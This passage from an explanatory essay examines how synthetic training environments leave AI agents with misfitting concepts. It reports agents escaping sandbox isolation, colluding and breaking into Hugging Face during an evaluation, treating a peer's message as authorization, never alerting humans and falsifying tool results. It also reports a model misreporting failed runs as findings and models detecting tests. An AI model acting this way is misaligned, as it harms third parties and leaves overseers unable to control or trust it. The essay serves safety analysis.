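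The difficulty seems to be mostly one of skill, because the instructions name the goal and explain the symbols, so an agent doesn't need to discover what a key or a door is. The hidden tiles are an exception, since a player has to learn that the same tile is worth touching in one condition and dangerous in another. We can't tell from a win rate whether an agent failed to learn that distinction or got lost. Several newer generations of models have appeared since this test.

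### Simulated customers and real ones

The simulated user may be the least realistic part of many synthetic environments. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a progression from cooperative simulated users to vague and emotional ones, and then to users with lasting personalities. It also reports that a mid-sized model trained with simulated users outperformed proprietary models, and that tests with real people confirmed the improvement.

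Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated users with people directly. They recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. For each measured habit, such as politeness, they compared the simulator's value $M$ with the human value $H$:

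$$\frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100.$$

A simulator that is polite twice as often as people are would score 67. The best simulator scored 76.0 on an overall index that also covers task success and ratings of the agent. Separate groups of people, compared with one another in the same way, scored 92.7.

The simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike. They tended to give all their information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake they quietly tried something else, whereas a person would object. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that inflates success rates. In tasks of similar difficulty, success rates differed by about 8 points between groups of people. The difference between simulated and human customers was about 10 points for GPT-4o and 17 for GPT-5.1. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people.

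An agent that practises with such customers may never need to detect that someone is confused or has lost patience. It can still have learned the concept of impatience from text, but practising with these customers doesn't reward using it. Their uniform style might also help an agent tell a test from real use.

The automatic score has a related flaw. It checks only whether the final database matches the expected one, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that it was largely unrelated to how people rated the service. A customer may leave annoyed although the database is correct, or satisfied after the agent has explained why the rules forbid a refund. This is a problem of goal fit, so adding typos or broken tools would not fix it. The study examined evaluation and did not train agents on the two kinds of customer, so it shows what training could miss but not what agents learn. Its human participants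 were also playing assigned roles, and people who have really missed a flight may behave even less predictably.

### Benchmark scores and real work

Benchmarks share many of the conveniences of synthetic environments, including clear instructions and automatic scoring. To find out how well benchmark scores predict real work, the research group Epoch AI gave models tasks that its own staff do and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees. In the November 2026 round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None met that standard, including the two that led Epoch's index of benchmark results. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on that index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

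A single index can also hide differences between models, because it combines several abilities. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. The two models shared the lead in the October round of Epoch's work tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that each met 65% of the grading criteria on average, and that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones that call for judgement. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) notes that the round had only 11 tasks. The round also didn't test whether training in synthetic environments caused the weaker results on open-ended tasks.

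Scores on real work are also rising quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often people judge an AI's work on a freelance project to be at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 2.5% for the best agent when the index was introduced and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, a record at the time. Clean training hasn't prevented these agents from making large gains outside the benchmarks.

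In the October round, GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that is more informative than the averages. Hong and colleagues describe a task in which it had to run a small experiment on other language models. It allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do.

Setting the limit too low was an error of skill that a human researcher could easily make. The second error was to treat "ran out of space" as if it meant "could not solve the problem". GPT-6 Astra could very probably explain the difference if asked, since its training text must contain many discussions of faulty experiments. If so, it had the human concept but did not use it when interpreting its own results. To detect this kind of failure, an evaluator would have to give a model results with a hidden fault in the set-up and see whether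 its conclusions changed, because asking it to define its terms would not reveal the problem.

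## From a misfitting concept to harm in deployment

A robot that carries off a towel is a nuisance. For a misfitting concept to do serious harm, more has to go wrong, and the argument that it will has five premises:

1. An agent learns the distinctions that its training rewards.
2. A clean environment rewards different distinctions from the ones the real world calls for.
3. Later training doesn't repair the difference.
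4. Testing doesn't reveal it.
5. The agent then acts on the wrong distinction competently enough to do serious harm.

The conclusion needs all five premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have about a 33% chance of being true. At 50% each, its chance would be about 3%. These figures are for one agent, and companies deploy many. If a hundred agents each had an independent 3% chance of doing serious harm, the chance that at least one did would be about 95%. Agents built on the same model aren't independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, but more of them might go wrong together.

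### Learning the wrong distinction and keeping it

An obvious objection to the first premise is that reward isn't the only source of an agent's concepts. A language model takes most of its concepts from human writing, and AlphaZero arrived at many human chess concepts although its training rewarded only results. But a weaker premise is enough for the argument, namely that reward influences which of the available distinctions guide behaviour, as it did for the model that learned to answer as "Alice". If two distinctions earn the same reward, the agent may settle on whichever is easier to learn.

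The second premise is false as a general claim. Agents trained without noise often did better in noisy games than agents trained with it, and language models that practised searching in invented worlds improved at answering real questions. The harm comes from missing counterexamples, as when a coin is always at the right-hand end in training. Every environment people write probably lacks counterexamples to something, but most of those gaps won't matter where the agent is used. Anyone relying on the premise therefore has to argue for it for each environment and each place of use.

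One objection to the third premise is that repair can be easy. Moving the coin in a few levels made the agent pursue the wrong goal much less often, and practice on real objects corrected most of a grasping robot's remaining errors. But the researchers knew which counterexample to add for the coin, and the robot got clear feedback from the real world. Repair goes less well without those advantages. KataGo learned to handle the rings its developer showed it and then lost to slightly different ones. Brown and Young's maze agents stayed attracted to features of the first object they had trained on.

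### Failures that stop an agent and failures that don't

A badly fitting concept often makes an agent bad at its job in ways that engineers quickly notice, which might seem to undermine the fifth premise. The swing-up controller trained without randomization soon broke a wheel, and the cube-tracking network trained without it was useless on real images.

However, competence depends on many concepts, and one of them can fit badly while the rest fit well. For example, the CoinRun agent avoided hazards but went to the wrong place, and KataGo misjudged a ring of stones while otherwise playing Go at a superhuman level.

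Competent failures can be dangerous because they lack the usual warning signs. The agent finishes its tasks and its logs record successes, which may persuade people to give it more to do. When GPT-6 Astra reported runs that had run out of space as a finding about other models, it produced a finished report with a false conclusion. Some competent failures can still be harmless and easy to spot, since people notice the effects; the owner of the mopping robot will soon miss the towel. A visible failure can also do harm, as when a delivery robot freezes on a level crossing.

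Serious harm requires access as well as capability, so the fifth premise depends on both. However skilfully the mopping robot pursues the wrong goal, it can ruin a towel but can't empty a bank account, because it has no access to one.

### "Exercise" and "real"

The best objection to the fourth premise is that testers don't have to stay inside the training environment. They have moved coins, hidden saws, and trained programs to attack KataGo, and each time they learned something that ordinary scores had not shown. But somebody first had to suspect the problem or run a long search. An agent that can recognize a test may also behave differently in it than in deployment.

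The human category "exercise" has two parts. Someone has arranged the event for practice or assessment, as in a fire drill, and nobody expects it to have consequences outside the exercise. The two usually go together, but an event arranged for practice can still cause real harm, such as a broken leg if someone pushes a colleague down the stairs during a drill.

In a sealed training environment, the task is always an exercise and every computer the agent can reach is part of it. The agent therefore has no more reason to separate these two facts than the mopping robot had to separate blue from wet. The missing counterexample is an assessment that isn't fully sealed, where the task is an exercise but some of the computers within reach belong to other people.

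An agent could mishandle the difference between a test and real use in several ways. It might not draw the distinction at all, and treat a customer's database like a practice copy. It might rely on a poor cue, such as neat wording, and mistake a careful customer's request for a test. Or it might classify every case as a person would, but behave well only when it detects a test. In that last case the problem is the agent's goal, not its concept, so a more accurate concept would make matters worse by helping it detect tests.

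### Can models tell tests from real use?

Models can tell tests from real use, though imperfectly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a live setting, and scored the transcript by the share of "test" answers. Depending on the model, the chance that a random test transcript scored higher than a random real one was between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. All of these models are now several releases old, so current ones may well do better.

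Some of the cues had little to do with testing. In a comparison of six models, all six rated real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model had written a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. GPT-5.4's answers about the same transcripts also varied greatly with the question. On two benchmarks built from realistic work, it almost never said that the motive was to measure performance, yet it usually said that the transcripts came from a test. It is reasonable to give both answers, which suggests that "test" covers several distinctions that happen to overlap.

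The ability to tell evaluation from real use doesn't come only from training on artificial tasks. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this distinction inside six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They took pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an evaluator, and averaged the differences in the network's activity to get a direction. This direction separated real chats from benchmark questions with a score above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. In the two models whose training stages they could compare, the distinction was present before any fine-tuning. Training on example answers strengthened it, and later stages changed it little. The chats and the benchmark also differ in topic and style, so the direction may partly track those differences.

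At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of the distinction, and what a model wrote was almost unrelated to what its internal activity indicated. This limits a check that some developers use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model called Beam says it is being tested during safety evaluations with how often it says so in real traffic. The rates were similar in all but one evaluation. The report acknowledges that a model's silence isn't evidence that it is unaware of being tested.

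It is less clear whether the distinction changes behaviour. Li and colleagues measured only what models could recognize when asked. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a comparison of 25 models in which only five had a compliance difference of more than 1%, and another study in which stated awareness had little effect. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes tests for covert misbehaviour in which reasoning about being evaluated reduced covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them. The effect seems to be small for most models and requests, but larger in some of the tests where developers would most want an accurate result.

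### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software. Each agent ran in a sandbox that should have isolated it from the internet and from other agents, but about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two staff members of METR, an AI evaluation group, wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research.

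Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

METR concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the evaluation was scored. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check their methods. Of 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest, about 60 seemed to be trying mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30 seemed to be looking mainly for solutions or other agents' attempts. An AI sorted the agents into these groups, and METR didn't check the results closely.

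The belief about the scorer was false. OpenAI's version made no such check, and the break-in did not improve the agents' scores. This factual error was understandable, since the published scoring code does penalize answers obtained in the wrong way, as a commenter points out in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

The agents' written reasoning suggests that most of them understood what was real well enough to distinguish the exercise from other people's property. One noted that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognized that the attack was outside the intended scope but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found that agents often recognized such limits but seldom acted on them, which is better described as a failure of goal fit than of boundary fit.

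Some lines did affect behaviour. A few agents refused to take part. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person), and the first agent obeyed. The vetoing agent had itself found the login details that made the break-in possible.

"Authorized" is a better candidate for a misfitting concept than "real". One agent wrote "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. When another agent posted "GO", the first treated this as authorization and carried on. A person would say that a colleague with no authority over Hugging Face can't authorize anything there. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams, and it believes the unauthorized communication began as a generalization from that training. If a teammate's instructions are always legitimate in training, an agent never needs to check where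 their authority comes from. Shah and colleagues' game agent made a similar mistake when it kept following a partner that led it the wrong way.

This explanation goes beyond the evidence. It rests on one agent's reasoning, and METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI reports that attempts to find hidden files and evaluation code became more common during one of the model's training runs, and that training then reinforced them. That is direct evidence of rewarded cheating, which doesn't require any confusion about concepts. The incident therefore strongly supports the fifth premise, because the agents were competent enough to do real damage, but it supports the first two much more weakly.

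It also complicates the fourth. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, so the original set-up exaggerated the danger from the product. But because the rate depends so much on the set-up, it is a poor guide to how the model would behave in untested set-ups.

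The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, not just at OpenAI.

### What staged deployment can catch

Since laboratory tests are an uncertain guide, a developer can release an agent to a few users under close review and relax the review as clean cases accumulate. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent cases without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that we can't rule out at 95% confidence satisfies

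$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The last column below adds the chance that a situation which arises once in 1,000 cases hasn't come up at all.

| Clean cases | Failure rate still possible | Chance of never meeting a one-in-1,000 situation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
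| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.005% |

Staged deployment is very good at finding common problems but poor at finding rare ones. If one home in ten had a blue towel on the floor, a trial in a hundred homes would almost certainly reveal the mopping robot's mistake.

A pilot in Utah illustrates the arithmetic. In October 2026 Nolla Health began using an AI to prescribe creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, doctors review the AI's recommendation for each of the first 100 patients before the prescription goes out. For roughly the next 500, they review it afterwards, and then oversight becomes lighter. If they find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% based on the first stage alone, 0.6% based on the second alone, and 0.5% based on both together.

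The company's chief medical adviser also mentions more than 10,000 cases tested in advance. Ten thousand cases without a problem would lower the limit to 0.03%, but only for patients and photographs like those in the test. The 100 live patients give a higher limit, but one that applies to actual use. It still doesn't cover diseases that none of those patients had, such as a rare one that looks like acne.

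An average error rate can also hide how little evidence there is about each kind of case. An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If all 1,250 cases were error-free, the overall error rate could be at most about 0.24%. But if the cases were spread evenly, there would be only six or seven patients per drug, and six error-free cases are consistent with an error rate of up to 39% for that drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that the system generally agreed with doctors in the first five months, and lists the small sample as a limitation.

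The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every failure and that the agent behaves the same way after review loosens. If reviewers notice only half the failures, a failure rate of 6% is still possible after 100 apparently clean cases. An agent that can tell whether someone is checking might behave worse when no one is. Reviewing more cases wouldn't help, because they would all show how the agent behaves when it is checked.

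Restricting what the agent may do often protects better than counting cases. Nolla's AI passes anything non-topical to a clinician, which limits the damage from errors that reviewers never see.

### Unfamiliar inputs, requests for help and monitoring

Rare situations would matter less if an agent could recognize them and stop. A detector of unfamiliar inputs compares each new observation with those from training and raises an alarm if the difference is large. Suppose 100 of 10,000 observations are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 90% of them but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the rest. Only 90 of its 585 alarms will be correct, so people may soon ignore it.

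A misfitting concept creates a harder problem, because the dangerous inputs may look familiar to the agent. A robot that has learned "patch of this blue" as its concept of a spill would classify a blue towel as an ordinary spill. A separate detector that compares whole images might pick up the towel's folds, but it would also react to harmless changes such as new curtains. KataGo's confidence around the fatal rings suggests that an agent's own certainty can't replace a detector.

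Asking for help has the same weakness. Trinh and colleagues' CoinRun agent mostly asked too late. Agents also need someone to ask and a reason to ask. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident and found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, or that they had no user to tell. The agent with the email proposal asked the other agents for permission rather than a human.

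A clean environment may encourage this, since a task that always has a solution never rewards an agent for stopping. OpenAI says it is expanding training that rewards agents for identifying broken tasks, requesting clarification or stopping safely. It has also begun building environments that teach agents to distrust unauthorized instructions. Both supply counterexamples that clean environments lack, but OpenAI's account of the incident includes no results from either.

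Monitoring in real use doesn't rely on the agent's judgement in this way. OpenAI has automatic monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but they weren't running on the July evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had used hindsight to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour.

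The incident was also a favourable case for monitoring, because the agents wrote down that their actions were out of scope. An agent with a misfitting concept would have no such misgivings. If the mopping robot wrote down its reasoning, it would write that it had found a spill and removed it. To catch the mistake, a monitor would have to compare that reasoning with the towel itself, using a better concept of a spill than the robot has. A monitor built from the same model may have the same misfitting concept.

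Records of actions aren't completely reliable either. METR found that agents had falsified tool results in about 7% of the transcripts, though all the examples it saw were small tests. METR's investigators had so much text to read that they delegated much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents".

### How the risk differs between kinds of agent

For robots, the second premise is well supported, because simulators get friction, contact and camera images wrong in ways that engineers can measure. Many of the resulting failures are visible, and one machine can do limited damage before someone switches it off. The exceptions are heavy or fast robots and large fleets that run the same policy. A thousand household robots with the same concept of a spill will make the same mistake, and a new product, such as a blue towel, could trigger it in many kitchens on the same day.

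Game-playing agents provide the clearest evidence for competent failure and pose almost no direct risk. The worst result of KataGo's misjudgement is a lost game. But as in the Go attacks, an opponent may search for a misfitting concept on purpose. An agent that handles money or guards a network also has opponents, so its failure rate among ordinary users may be a poor guide to its failure rate under attack.

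The early premises are weaker for language-model agents, and the later ones are stronger. These agents start with human concepts, so they are unlikely to confuse a towel with a spill. But they can often recognize a test, and they can act on many computer systems at once, faster than people can review their actions. The concepts to check for misfits are those that matter mainly once an agent can act, such as "authorized", "finished" and "my task". These words are common in human writing, but a synthetic environment may never require an agent to apply them to an unclear case.
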